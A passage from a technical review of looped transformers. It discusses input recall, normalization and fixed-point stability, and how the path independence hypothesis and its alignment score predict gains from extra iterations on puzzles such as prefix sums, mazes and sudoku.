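Here J = ∂f/∂z and B = ∂f/∂x, both at the fixed point. In the one-number example, J is a and B is b, which gives b/(1 − a), the slope of the limit found earlier. If the spectral radius of J is below 1, the inverse is also a sum:

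(I − J)^{-1}·B = B + J·B + J²·B + …

The term B is the effect of the input supplied at the latest iteration, J·B is the effect of the input supplied one iteration earlier, and so on. Old contributions fade, just as they do without recall, but each iteration adds a new one.

Labovich proves that the derivative of z_t with respect to x converges to the same expression. Training by ordinary unrolling therefore produces a gradient that approaches the true sensitivity of the end state to the input, whereas without recall the gradient would approach zero. The limit can still be zero if the block ignores the input, so recall allows the end state to depend on the input but doesn't guarantee that it will.

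The carried-over state can also interfere with the new input. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and x = 1, a state of −1/9 cancels the input exactly, and the next state is 0. In a state with many dimensions, the part that points along the injected vector can likewise amplify or cancel it. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) remove that part before each injection so that the input always arrives at the same strength. This lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with the best earlier scheme, so the interference seems to have been a minor problem in their language models.

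### Where the input enters the block

A transformer block has two sublayers: attention, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Each sublayer computes an update and adds it to what came in, which creates a direct route through the block called the residual path. To include the input x, the network mixes it with the current state z using learned matrices W_z and W_x, giving g(z, x) = W_z·z + W_x·x. Labovich compares two places to use this mixture.

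In *external recall*, the usual design, the mixture replaces the state at the start of the iteration:

v = g(z, x) + h_1(g(z, x)), then z_next = v + h_2(v).

In *internal recall*, which Labovich introduces, the state stays on the residual path and the mixture only enters the calculation of the updates:

v = z + h_1(g(z, x)), then z_next = v + h_2(g(v, x)).

The functions h_1 and h_2 are the attention and MLP updates. Both designs have the same number of weights and need almost the same amount of computation.

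To see how they differ, reduce the block to one sublayer and the state to one number. Let p be the slope of the mixture with respect to the state, and q the slope of the update with respect to the mixture. The slope of a whole iteration, which has to lie between −1 and 1 for local attraction, is

(1 + q)·p for external recall and 1 + q·p for internal recall.

Suppose the update barely responds to small changes, so q is about 0. External recall then gives a slope of about p, and the fixed point attracts whenever |p| is below 1. Internal recall gives a slope of about 1 for any p, because the residual path carries every disturbance forward at full size. Its fixed point attracts only if the update counteracts disturbances, with q·p between −2 and 0. With p = 0.5, the fixed point attracts for q between −3 and 1 under external recall, and between −4 and 0 under internal recall. These ranges are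 equally wide, but q = 0 is well inside the first and at the edge of the second.

To illustrate the geometry condition, Labovich drew random pairs of slopes and moved each pair to the stable region. In the median pair for external recall, the smaller slope was 41% as large as the other. For internal recall it was 0.9%, so the stable solutions tend to lie near the edges, where one slope is almost zero. This toy calculation assumes that the matrices share their eigenvectors, but trained networks behaved similarly. Without outer normalization, sudoku networks with external recall usually converged, while those with internal recall did not converge on any of the puzzles tested.

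In ordinary deep transformers, an unbroken residual path helps because it carries the gradient back to the input through many layers. With recall, the gradient already has a short route to the input at every iteration, so the network needs the residual path less, and that path hinders convergence.

### What outer normalization adds

Outer normalization rescales the state after the residual addition. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each position's vector v by the root mean square of its entries. Leaving aside learned scaling factors, its Jacobian is

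(1/s)·(I − u·u^T),

where s is the root mean square and u is the unit vector in the direction of v. It therefore divides every disturbance by s and removes the part of the disturbance that only makes v longer or shorter. If the block has enlarged the vector to s = 5, a disturbance shrinks fivefold. This factor enters the Jacobian of the whole iteration, so the normalization can bring its spectral radius below 1 even when the rest of the block stretches the state.

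Labovich measured this in trained sudoku networks. One with external recall had a spectral radius of 0.96 at its fixed points, and removing normalization from the calculation at the same states raised it to 5.59. For a similar network with internal recall, the radius rose from 0.89 to 3.96. In some two-layer networks trained with a high learning rate, the radius without normalization exceeded 1,000.

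All the converged states had a spectral radius below 1, but this is weak support for the theory, since iteration almost never converges to a fixed point whose spectral radius is above 1. The comparison with and without normalization is more informative, but it uses only five puzzles per configuration and does not show what a network trained without normalization would have learned. Labovich also checked whether normalization stabilizes the state simply by making all positions alike. It did not, at least in single-layer networks, where the average similarity between positions fell by more than half on the way to the fixed point.

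### Tests on chess, sudoku and prefix sums

For the main experiments, Labovich trained single-layer transformers of about one million weights with progressive loss and a maximum of 30 iterations, then ran them for 500. He trained the prefix-sum networks on 32-bit strings and tested them on 512-bit strings. The chess networks were trained on puzzles rated below 1600 and tested on puzzles rated 1600 to 2000. For sudoku, difficulty was the number of times a standard solver had to backtrack, and the hardest fifth formed the test set.

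The table gives the percentage of hard problems solved completely, averaged over ten training runs. Each entry is the best result over several learning rates and two variants of normalization.

| Network | Chess | Sudoku | 512-bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall, no outer normalization | 11.6 | 3.1 | 0 |
| No recall, outer normalization | 17.2 | 8.5 | 0 |
| External recall, no outer normalization | 36.8 | 21.3 | 95.6 |
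| External recall, outer normalization | 41.3 | 16.8 | 99.9 |
| Internal recall, no outer normalization | 25.6 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| Internal recall, outer normalization | 36.2 | 34.7 | 98.8 |
| 15 separate layers, not looped | 40.5 | 0.2 | not tested |

On every task, the best network with recall solved at least twice as many hard problems as the best one without. Extra weights can't explain the difference. Recall added only about 0.13 million of them, and the 15-layer networks, which had at least 11.9 million, solved almost no hard sudoku puzzles. Chess was the only task where the 15-layer networks did about as well as the best looped ones.

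Labovich attributes the zero scores on prefix sums to the change in length. A state for 512 positions has different fixed points from a state for 32, so a network that has learned to choose among the fixed points for 32 can't apply what it learned to 512. Sudoku grids and chessboards keep their size, and networks without recall had some success on them. But the longer strings also need many more iterations, which gives a network without recall more time to lose its input, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Networks without recall also don't always fail at this length, since the convolutional ones that Bansal and colleagues trained with progressive loss solved some of the 512-bit strings.

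The evidence for outer normalization is more mixed. It rescued internal recall on all three tasks, as the theory predicts, with the largest gain on prefix sums. With external recall, it lowered accuracy on sudoku from 21.3% to 16.8% and raised it on chess from 36.8% to 41.3%. The chess gain came from a gated unit that blends the old state with the update, which Labovich counts as a form of outer normalization although it adds weights of its own. Plain rescaling gave 37.0% on chess, almost the same as using no outer normalization.

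The learning rate also affected stability, because higher rates produced a larger spectral radius in W_z, the matrix that carries the old state forward. Among networks with external recall and no outer normalization, every run in which this radius exceeded 1.1 scored zero on the hard problems. This matches the one-number example, where recall stops working once a is too large. Outer normalization can compensate for a large radius in W_z. In one sudoku network, the spectral radius was 3.90 for W_z but 0.96 for the whole iteration. That network still solved only 2.4% of the hard puzzles.

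Labovich describes the three properties as necessary but not sufficient. The sudoku measurements clearly support the claim that they are not sufficient, since one network with external recall converged on four of the five puzzles but solved none of the hard ones. The measurements fit the claim of necessity less well. The most accurate configuration converged on only two of five puzzles, and networks with internal recall and no outer normalization converged on none, yet solved an average of 27.1% of new puzzles at the training difficulty. Five puzzles are too few to be conclusive, but a network can evidently solve some problems without reaching a fixed point.

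### Random weights, with and without recall

To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) iterated 12-layer transformers with random weights in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They copied the normalization layouts of several looped language models, ran each with and without recall, and used the state after 128 iterations as an approximate fixed point. The state settled under most layouts with recall, but no layout was stable without it.

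One layout without recall only appeared to converge. Its sublayers normalized their inputs, but nothing limited the state itself, which kept growing. Each update therefore became smaller relative to the state and changed the state's direction less and less. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so the similarity between each state and the state after 128 iterations was high even though the state never stopped moving. Checking the state's length as well as its direction reveals the growth.

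To explain the effect of recall, Blayney and colleagues split the update into a linear and a nonlinear part, following Prairie and colleagues:

z_{t+1} = A·z_t + B·e + R(z_t, e).

Here e is the embedded input and R contains the attention and MLP updates. Without recall, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1. With recall by concatenation, the model concatenates the state and the input at each position and multiplies the result by a D × 2D matrix, where D is the length of the state vector. A is the left half of this matrix.

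Before training, the entries of A are independent random numbers with standard deviation σ. By the circular law, a theorem about large random matrices, the eigenvalues of A fill a disc of radius σ√D. If σ is less than 1/√D, the probability that the spectral radius is below 1 therefore approaches 1 as D grows. Xavier initialization, a common default, gives the entries of a D × 2D matrix a variance of 2/(3D), which makes the radius √(2/3), or about 0.82, for any large D. Recall by concatenation thus starts training with a spectral radius below 1. In three pretrained language models that researchers had converted into looped ones, the radius was still below 1 after training, at between 0.45 and 0.52. But the design doesn't keep it below 1, and in the unstable training runs that Prairie and colleagues examined, it had risen to 1 or more.

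This argument ignores R, which contains nearly all of the network's computation. At a fixed point, the full Jacobian is A + ∂R/∂z, so R can destabilize a network whose A is stable or stabilize one whose A is the identity. When internal recall works, it works because R stabilizes the network. The argument also fails for models that normalize the state, including Huginn and Ouro. Even where the argument applies, some random 16-layer networks ended up oscillating.

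In the random-weight tests, only Ouro's arrangement remained unstable with recall. It normalizes the input and output of each sublayer, and normalizes the state again at the end of every loop. It therefore has outer normalization, which Labovich found reliable when combined with recall. Blayney and colleagues do not explain the instability. One possible reason is that normalizing a sublayer's output gives every update a fixed size, so the updates can't shrink as the state approaches a fixed point. Training may overcome this. Labovich trained networks with the same kind of sublayers but no normalization at the end of the loop, and with external recall they solved 90% of 512-bit strings at the best learning rate.

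Recall may not always raise accuracy at the training depth. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, trained matched language models with and without recall and ran them only at that depth. In the design that loops the middle layers, recall added 4 to 7 points on two coding benchmarks and a set of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, but it lowered scores by 3.6 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on GSM8K, two mathematics benchmarks. They suggest that repeatedly adding the original input may pull the state back when a calculation needs to move away from that input, though they did not test this explanation. With one run per design, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

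### Local attraction and the starting state

In the one-number example, recall made the end state independent of the starting state. For real networks, Labovich proves only a local version of this. If the state converges to a fixed point with a spectral radius below 1, a sufficiently small change in the starting state doesn't affect where it ends up. The proof doesn't show how small the change must be, or whether the usual starting state leads to a good fixed point.

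Adding recall to the earlier tanh rule shows how much this leaves open. Let

z_{t+1} = tanh(2·z_t + 0.1·x).

With x = 1, a state that starts at 1 settles at about 0.966, and one that starts at −1 settles at about −0.946. Both fixed points attract nearby states and move smoothly when x changes, so each meets the conditions for local attraction and input-dependence. But the same input leads to two end states, and at most one can be the right answer.

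Trained networks may do better than the theory guarantees. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* changed the injected prompt partway through a run of Huginn without changing the state.

In all 30 configurations in that 2026 paper, the final answer switched to the one for the new prompt. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one was at or near the top of the model's ranking within about four. However, the paired prompts differed by only one word, so the old state may already have been close to the new fixed point, in which case local attraction would be enough to explain the switch.

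## Does path independence predict which models gain from extra iterations?

A path-independent network has only one possible end state for a given input, whereas the last tanh rule had two. Anil and colleagues proposed that path independence largely determines which networks benefit from running longer, and they devised a score to measure it. Their experiments on small puzzles support the idea. Later work has confirmed that training from random starting states can help, but the score did poorly in a direct test on looped transformers.

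### Definition and hypothesis

A network is path-independent on a given input if iterating its block leads to the same long-run behaviour from any initial latent state. If the state converges, it approaches the same fixed point z* from every z_0. The definition also allows a limit cycle, provided that it is the same one from every z_0.

Contraction guarantees path independence, but it is unclear whether enforcing contraction limits what a network can compute. Anil and colleagues therefore studied networks without a built-in guarantee. Such a network can have several fixed points for one input, so it may or may not learn path independence.

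The Path Independence Hypothesis predicts that, among models that fit the training data, those "with a path independent function are better able to exploit more test-time iterations" than those with a path-dependent one, and so reach higher accuracy. The training-data condition is necessary because a rule such as z → (z+1)/2 is path-independent but does not depend on the puzzle.

Anil and colleagues motivate the hypothesis with two familiar computations. One is gradient descent, which minimizes a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. If the function is convex with a single lowest point and the steps are small enough, gradient descent converges to that point from any start. For example, the function ½(z₁² + k·z₂²) has its minimum at (0, 0) when k is positive. With a step size of 1, each step sets z₁ to 0 and multiplies z₂ by 1 − k. Cutting z₂ a thousandfold takes 66 steps when k is 0.1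 and 688 when k is 0.01. The problem with the smaller k is harder, but the same procedure solves it by running longer.

In a weather simulation, by contrast, each step moves the simulated clock forward. Running the simulation past Tuesday gives a forecast for Thursday rather than a better one for Tuesday, and starting from a different state gives different weather. The chess networks whose performance peaked at their training depth and then collapsed look more like the weather simulation.

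### Why weight sharing and recall are necessary

A network with separate weights in each layer ends at its last layer. It has no long-run behaviour, so the definition doesn't apply to it.

Without recall, the input affects the computation only through the starting state. If the end state doesn't depend on the starting state, it can't depend on the input either, so the network gives every puzzle the same answer. Any network without recall that solves its training puzzles must therefore be path-dependent. Unlike Labovich's proof, this argument doesn't assume smoothness or typical weights, but it rules out only full path independence.

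Anil and colleagues point out that deep equilibrium models have the same two ingredients for a different reason, which is to make the implicit gradient possible. They add that this gradient is already independent of how the model reaches the end state.

Weight sharing and recall are not sufficient, however, since the one-number rule with a = 1 has both and never loses its starting value.

### The Asymptotic Alignment score

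To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run each input twice from very different starting states and compare the end states. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the Asymptotic Alignment (AA) score works as follows:

1. Start from the zero vector and run the network on each input. Call the end states z₁′ and z₂′.
2. Swap them. Run the network on x₁ again, this time starting from z₂′, and on x₂ starting from z₁′. Call the new end states z₁″ and z₂″.
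3. Compute the cosine similarity between z₁′ and z₁″, and between z₂′ and z₂″.
4. Average the two similarities.

A score of 1 means that, for each input, the final latent states of both runs point in the same direction. In practice, the calculation uses larger batches, and the main prefix-sum analysis used ten starting states per input. Unlike the maze-swapping test of Bansal and colleagues, the score compares latent states, so it can be computed without the right answers.

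The rule z → a·z + x shows how the score behaves. Let the inputs be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), and run T iterations each time. Starting from zero, the end states are

z₁′ = (s, 0) and z₂′ = (0, s), where s = 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1).

After the swap, the run on x₁ starts from (0, s). Its first component builds up to s as before, while its second component, left over from the other input, becomes a^T·s. So z₁″ = (s, a^T·s), and the cosine similarity with z₁′ is

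1/√(1 + a^(2T)).

The other input gives the same value by symmetry. With a = 0.5 and T = 10, the two end states for x₁ are (1.998, 0) and (1.998, 0.002), and the score is almost 1. With a = 1, the end states are (10, 0) and (10, 10), which are 45 degrees apart, so the score is about 0.71. It is the same for any T because the leftover component never fades.

| a | T = 10 | T = 32 | T = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
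| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.742 | 0.810 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 1.05 | 0.523 | 0.205 | 0.000 |

In the second row, the rule is path-independent with a = 0.99, but after 10 iterations its score is barely higher than that of the path-dependent rule below it. A low score after a short run may therefore only mean that the effect of the starting state has not yet faded.

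A path-dependent network can also get a high score. Suppose a network did nothing after the swap, so that the run on x₁ stayed at z₂′. The network would be completely path-dependent, and its score would be the similarity between the end states of two different inputs. If those end states were (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), the score would be 0.99. The score is informative only if different inputs lead to end states with clearly different directions.

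This problem is less of a concern for Anil and colleagues' results, because they repeated their analysis with three measures that are much more sensitive to small differences. One of these falls from 1 to 0.37 when the two states, scaled to length 1, are only 0.0002 apart. The relation to accuracy looked much the same with all three.

The AA score uses cosine similarity rather than plain distance because distance depends on scale. If one network's states are twice as long as another's but otherwise identical, the distances between its states are also twice as large, even though the two networks behave the same way. The derivative of the end state with respect to the starting state was another candidate, but it takes a lot of computation and only covers small changes in the starting state. The AA score needs just two runs per input, and its starting states are far apart, since each encodes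 the network's result for another puzzle.

### Searching for a bad starting state

A network could pass this test with swapped end states but fail with other starting states. Anil and colleagues therefore searched for the worst case, using an optimizer to find a starting state whose end state pointed as far as possible from the original one. They put no limit on how far the starting state could move, and repeated the search from several initial guesses. The table gives the results for 13 × 13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

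| Network | AA score | Accuracy | Similarity after attack | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path-dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path-independent, strings | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Path-dependent, strings | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |

All four networks have recall. The path-dependent maze network solved most mazes from its usual starting state, but the search found starting states from which it solved none, a failure that its ordinary accuracy would not have revealed.

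The comparison is slightly uneven because the path-independent networks ran for up to 500 iterations, while the path-dependent ones ran for at most 12 on mazes and 11 on strings, the limits that gave them the highest accuracy. A longer run leaves more time for the effect of a bad starting state to fade. But the path-dependent networks would not have benefited from longer runs, because their accuracy drops beyond those limits.

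The failure to find a bad start for the path-independent networks is also limited evidence that none exists. The optimizer follows the slope of the end state with respect to the starting state. Near an attractor, this slope shrinks roughly like ρ(J)^t, so it is practically zero after 500 iterations. The search would therefore probably find a distant second attractor only if it began close to it. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that none of the measures they considered can verify path independence for every starting state.

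### Correlation across networks

For the main test, Anil and colleagues trained many prefix-sum and maze networks under different conditions and compared their scores with their accuracy. The prefix-sum networks came in groups of 12, which covered two training depths (6 and 32 iterations), three learning rates, and training with or without weight normalization, which separates each weight vector's length from its direction. Some groups found the end state by plain iteration, and others used Anderson acceleration, which combines several previous states to reach a fixed point faster. The groups also differed in whether they computed gradients by ordinary backpropagation through the iterations or used the implicit gradient.

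Each prefix-sum network then ran on 300 strings at each of five lengths from 16 to 256 bits, with 512 iterations of Anderson acceleration, 16 times the largest training depth. The maze networks, trained on 9 × 9 mazes, ran on 13 × 13 and 25 × 25 mazes, for 100 and 400 iterations in most cases.

Accuracy in these long runs was high for networks with high AA scores and low for those with low scores. The pattern held across solvers and gradient methods, and at each string length separately. It was clearest with many iterations. When run for only as many iterations as in training, every network did badly on the longer strings, whatever its score. In a related comparison, path-independent networks became steadily more accurate with more iterations, while path-dependent networks sometimes overthought, losing accuracy with more iterations even on strings of the training length.

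The results appear as scatter plots with trend lines but no correlation coefficients, so it is hard to say how precisely the score predicts accuracy. Part of the pattern may also come from instability. When Anil and colleagues examined individual inputs, they found that low alignment almost always meant that the solver had diverged. A network whose state grows without limit will have a low score and low accuracy, and one could recognize such a network without computing an AA score.

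Three further tasks gave the same qualitative result:

- *Blurred digits.* Networks learned to classify handwritten digits with slight blur and then faced much stronger blur. Error rates at the training levels were between 1% and 5%.
- *Matrix inversion.* Networks learned to invert matrices and then faced matrices with worse condition numbers, for which small errors have larger effects on the inverse.
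- *Edge copying.* Given a graph with a number on each edge, the network had to output those numbers, and the test graphs were larger than those in training.

In each case, networks with low AA scores generalized poorly. These results make it less likely that the correlation holds only for puzzles with long chains of steps. However, Anil and colleagues note that it is less clear that harder inputs need more iterations in perception tasks such as image classification. A correlation in those tasks may reflect general robustness more than a benefit from extra computation.

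### A less favourable test on looped transformers

In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the score on three groups of 16 looped transformers. The networks within a group differed only in their random seed. One group learned prefix sums. The other two learned running products of permutations, in which each input element reorders a set of objects and each output is the combined effect of all the reorderings so far. One of these groups used all 24 reorderings of four objects, and the other used 60 of the 120 reorderings of five objects.

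Zhang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 32 elements. They computed the AA score on those lengths and compared it with accuracy on inputs of 64 and 128 elements. They did the same for a measure they call frontier completion, which is the share of a 32-element input that a network solves within the iterations allowed by the training schedule. The networks solve an input from left to right, at a roughly constant number of positions per iteration. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on the longer inputs.

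| Task | AA score | Frontier completion |
|---|---|---|
| Four objects | +0.31 | +0.83 |
| Five objects | −0.66 | +0.90 |
| Prefix sums | +0.21 | +0.58 |

With 16 networks, a rank correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The two positive correlations for the AA score are smaller than this, and the one that is large enough is negative, the opposite of the expected direction.

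The negative correlation probably comes from networks that never learned the task. Only 8 of 22 training runs on five objects succeeded under the schedule this group used, and the others never got past the second position. Zhang and colleagues found that networks that settled early generalized worse. A network that quickly settles on the same useless state wherever it starts gets a high AA score. The hypothesis excludes such networks because they don't fit the training data. Still, the result shows that the score means little unless one also checks accuracy.

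The four-object result has a different limitation. The original correlation was clearest with many extra iterations, and this test hardly involved any. The number of iterations grew with the logarithm of the input length, so the networks ran for about 8 iterations on 32 elements and about 10 on 128. When Zhang and colleagues ran some four-object networks for longer, accuracy on 32-element inputs rose from 69% at 8 iterations to 97% at 16, then fell to 78% at 48. They did not report whether the AA score predicts the size of that later fall, which would be a more direct test of the hypothesis.

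The prefix-sum group is the fairest test of the three. Its networks ran one iteration per element, so they ran four times as many for 128 elements as for 32, but the correlation was only 0.21. These networks varied only by seed, whereas Anil and colleagues had varied the learning rate, training depth and normalization in the original experiments, which produced both very stable and very unstable networks. A score can separate those extremes and still fail to rank networks that resemble each other. Frontier completion also has an advantage, because it requires the right answers and the AA score does not.

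### Limits on what a path-independent network gains

Knutson and colleagues tested the best maze network from Anil and colleagues on larger mazes than those used to measure the correlation in the original experiments. Its accuracy was nearly perfect up to 59 × 59 and then declined. More iterations improved accuracy up to a point and never reduced it, but raising the limit from 1,000 to 3,000 made no difference at any size. Path independence prevented overthinking on these mazes but did not ensure that the network could solve every larger maze.

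Accuracy also depended on a solver setting. This network uses Broyden's method, which gradually builds an approximation to the inverse of a Jacobian, and the setting limits how detailed that approximation can become. With a limit of 40, apparently the original value, the network failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues obtained the results above with a limit of 1,000, which uses more memory.

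So a network with an insufficient solver can seem unable to use extra computation even when its weights would allow it. Conversely, Anil and colleagues observed that networks trained with Broyden's method struggle to find their fixed points when they run by plain iteration. An AA score therefore depends on the network, the solver and the number of steps, and anyone who changes the solver should measure it again.

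### Changing path independence on purpose

A correlation between the score and accuracy could have a common cause, such as a learning rate that happens to make networks both stable and accurate. To test for cause and effect, Anil and colleagues took the 12 prefix-sum networks that used plain iteration and ordinary backpropagation and retrained them with one change at a time:

- *Random starting states.* Half the training examples started from the zero vector and half from Gaussian noise. They kept the zero vector because the networks would start from it at test time.
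- *Random depths.* The number of iterations varied from batch to batch, between 3 and 63 for six networks and between 32 and 64 for the other six.
- *An alignment penalty.* For each input, the network ran from three random starting states. The average dot product between the three end states was added to the training loss, which rewarded the network for ending in different places.

The first two changes raised both the AA score and accuracy. The penalty lowered both, and the penalized networks stayed close to the same trend line.

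The most striking cases are networks trained with only six iterations. After retraining with random starting states, some of them did badly at six iterations, even on strings of the training length. Given many more iterations, they reached perfect accuracy on those strings and nearly perfect accuracy on 64-bit strings. They had not come close to converging during training, so they had learned a step that leads to the answer when repeated often enough.

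These experiments show that training procedures designed to change path independence also change accuracy in the predicted direction, at least for prefix sums. They don't isolate path independence as the cause, because each procedure also changes something else.

The original networks trained at 6 or 32 iterations, an average of 19. With random depths, the average was about 40, so these networks had much more training on long runs. They also had to produce the right answer at many stopping points, which directly trains a network to keep an answer once it has found it. Either difference could have improved accuracy in long runs without any contribution from path independence.

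Randomizing the starting state is a cleaner intervention because it doesn't change the training depth. But it also exposes the block to a much wider range of states, and the network may learn a more robust step from this variety, much as image classifiers benefit from distorted training images. The experiment can't show whether that robustness is how path independence arises or a separate benefit that comes with it.

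The penalty has the most obvious side effect, because it rewards large end states as well as disagreement between them. A dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so two opposite end states v and −v have a dot product of −‖v‖², which becomes more negative as v grows. Large states can drown out the recalled input. The penalty also competes with the ordinary loss for the same weights. A network that did worse when trained with the penalty might have done so even if its end states had still agreed.

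No single side effect explains all three results, which is a reason to take the causal claim seriously. A stronger test would keep the average depth and the length of the state fixed while changing only the agreement between end states.

### Random starting states in later models

Random starting states have also helped newer puzzle solvers. In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) retrained the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that originally iterated on sudoku grids and mazes from a fixed starting state. They first used random starting states, then also added a little noise at every step.

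To measure how much a model depends on its starting state, they calculated the gap between its average accuracy over 128 random starts and its accuracy from a single start for each puzzle. The table gives this gap in percentage points and the accuracy of a single run at 16 iterations, the maximum used in training.

| Training | Sudoku gap | Sudoku accuracy | Maze gap | Maze accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
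| Fixed start | 3.58 | 84.8% | 28.60 | 44.9% |
| Random starts | 0.10 | 86.0% | 3.73 | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise | 0.13 | 86.4% | 1.33 | 82.2% |

Random starts alone shrank the gap on mazes by a factor of more than seven and raised accuracy by 24 points. The gain on sudoku was small, but it remained when the full method was averaged over five seeds (86.2% against 84.3%). The network trained with random starts and noise improved further when run for 64 iterations instead of 16, reaching 93.0% on sudoku and 88.9% on mazes.

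The network with the fixed start also gained from extra iterations. On a sample of the sudoku puzzles, it eventually reached 93%, but needed almost four times as many iterations. Lower dependence on the starting state made the extra iterations more efficient here, but the network could gain from them without it.

Running the retrained network 128 times on each puzzle, for 64 iterations each, and keeping the run whose state was changing least at the end raised sudoku accuracy from 93.0% to 99.8%. Choosing between runs could not have helped if every run on a puzzle had ended in the same state. So for about one puzzle in fifteen, the outcome must still have depended on the starting state or on noise during the run, despite the very small gap at 16 iterations. Huang and colleagues therefore require only that most starting states lead to some attractor that gives the right answer, rather than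 requiring a single fixed point per input.

Their method failed on a maze dataset in which most mazes have several equally short paths but only one is labeled correct in the training data. Extra iterations left accuracy flat or slightly lower, and random starting states and noise became counterproductive. Each valid path could have its own attractor, and training would then reward one and penalize the rest without any pattern the network could learn. When they built a dataset with a unique shortest path per maze, extra iterations helped again. Prefix sums and the original mazes also have exactly one right answer, which may be part of why path independence worked so well on them.

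A separate team, also Huang and colleagues, tried random starting states in their matched looped language models. Compared with starting from the embedded input, random starts raised scores by more than one point on two of ten benchmarks and lowered them by more than one point on four. The largest gain was 3.3 points on a set of science questions, and the largest loss was 2.1 points on a coding benchmark. The results show no general improvement from random starts at the training depth, but they don't contradict the hypothesis, because the team measured neither path independence nor accuracy beyond that depth. Geiping and colleagues report path independence in Huginn, another looped language model.

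Dependence on the starting state can be useful when there is a good way to choose between runs. In *C-voting*, Kubo, Kamiya and colleagues (2026) ran recurrent puzzle solvers from many random starting states and kept the most confident answer, measured by the probability of the network's most likely digit, averaged over the blank cells. With 4,096 starts, a solver called AKOrN solved 94.4% of hard sudoku puzzles, compared with 89.5% under an earlier selection rule that was already a large improvement on a single run.

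A perfectly path-independent network would gain nothing from this method, since all 4,096 runs would end with the same answer. The hypothesis concerns longer runs, and a network that does poorly on those may still benefit from extra computation spent on more runs. These can also proceed in parallel, as Kubo and colleagues point out, whereas the iterations of one long run must be done in order.

### Checking a single prediction

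The AA score averages over many inputs, but Anil and colleagues also computed alignment for individual strings of 16 to 256 bits. They used the 12 prefix-sum networks trained with mixed starting states, which were the most accurate in their experiments. Correct predictions mostly had high alignment and wrong ones mostly had low alignment, at the training length and at the other lengths.

A user can check an answer without labels by running the network on the same input from two or more starting states and distrusting the answer if the end states differ. For a task like prefix sums, an ordinary program can verify the output, but many problems have no such program.

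The check works only for networks that are already accurate on their training distribution. A badly trained network can reach the same wrong end state from every starting point, so perfect alignment does not show that its answer is correct. Even a good network can reliably settle on a wrong answer when the input differs in kind from its training data, as the maze network did in other tests by Knutson and colleagues.

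For these 12 networks, low alignment usually meant that the solver had diverged, which a user could also detect by watching how much the state changes per step. However, some runs ended in limit cycles, where the state keeps changing, and their alignment was still high and their answers mostly right. Unlike a rule that rejects every unsettled state, the alignment check would have kept those answers. Anil and colleagues present the separation as a histogram and give no error rates, so a user would have to choose a threshold on labelled examples before relying on the check without labels.

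## Must the latent state settle at a single point?

Some of the prefix-sum runs that ended in limit cycles still gave right answers, and Anil and colleagues and Knutson and colleagues both found networks that solve mazes almost perfectly while their latent states keep moving. These results are hard to reconcile with a common explanation, that good networks can run for longer because they converge to fixed points. Bansal and colleagues held that their networks do converge this way and therefore need no stopping rule. Labovich argues more generally that a looped model should be safe to run for any number of iterations, and that "only fixed points offer this guarantee".

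### High alignment without convergence

Convergence and path independence are separate properties. A network that ends in the same cycle from every start is path-independent even though it never converges. The tanh rule with recall does converge, but it is path-dependent.

Anil and colleagues first compared two equilibrium models trained on 9 × 9 mazes. One was trained with the implicit gradient and the other with *phantom gradients*, which replace the matrix inverse in the implicit gradient's formula with an approximation that takes less compute, in this case from two damped iterations of the block. For each model they measured the residual ‖f(x, z) − z‖, the distance one more iteration would move the state.

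| Gradient | Maze size | Residual | AA score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 9 × 9 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 99.99% |
| Phantom | 9 × 9 | 11.83 | 0.96 | 99.96% |
| Implicit | 25 × 25 | 0.011 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Phantom | 25 × 25 | 0.016 | 0.99 | 99.88% |

With the 40 solver steps allowed on small mazes, the phantom-gradient network was still far from a fixed point, yet its answers were almost all right and hardly depended on the starting state. Residuals were smaller on the larger mazes because the solver had up to 400 steps. The experiment shows that a network can learn path independence without converging during training, but this network did settle when given enough steps.

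Longer states give larger residuals, which could explain part of the gap between 11.83 and 1.4. The accuracies come from 500 mazes, so if each maze were scored as right or wrong, accuracy in a single run would be a multiple of 0.2%. Figures such as 99.96% are not, so they may be per-pixel accuracies or averages over several runs.

The second experiment is a better test. Anil and colleagues trained one maze network by ordinary backpropagation and ran it for up to 200 steps with plain iteration and with Broyden's method. The two solvers ended in different limit cycles, but accuracy was 99.98% and 99.97% respectively, and the AA score was 0.99 with both. Changing the solver changes the rule that produces the next state, whereas path independence concerns different starting states under one solver, so the difference between the cycles doesn't count against it.

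These cycles were small. Under plain iteration, the residual was about 0.9% of the state's length on 9 × 9 mazes, 0.49% on 13 × 13 mazes and 1.5% on 25 × 25 mazes. Two vectors of equal length that differ by 1.5% have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999, so the movement would barely change the AA score. Such a network has arguably settled for practical purposes. Anil and colleagues also found mazes on which both solvers reached nearly the same resting state, but did not count how often each outcome occurred.

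### Two points instead of one

Knutson and colleagues studied the maze solver of Bansal and colleagues, which they call DT-Net, and the best maze network of Anil and colleagues, which they call PI-Net. They ran each network on 100 mazes of each size. They discarded the first 3,000 iterations, after which any early movement should have died out, and kept the 400 states from iterations 3,001 to 3,400.

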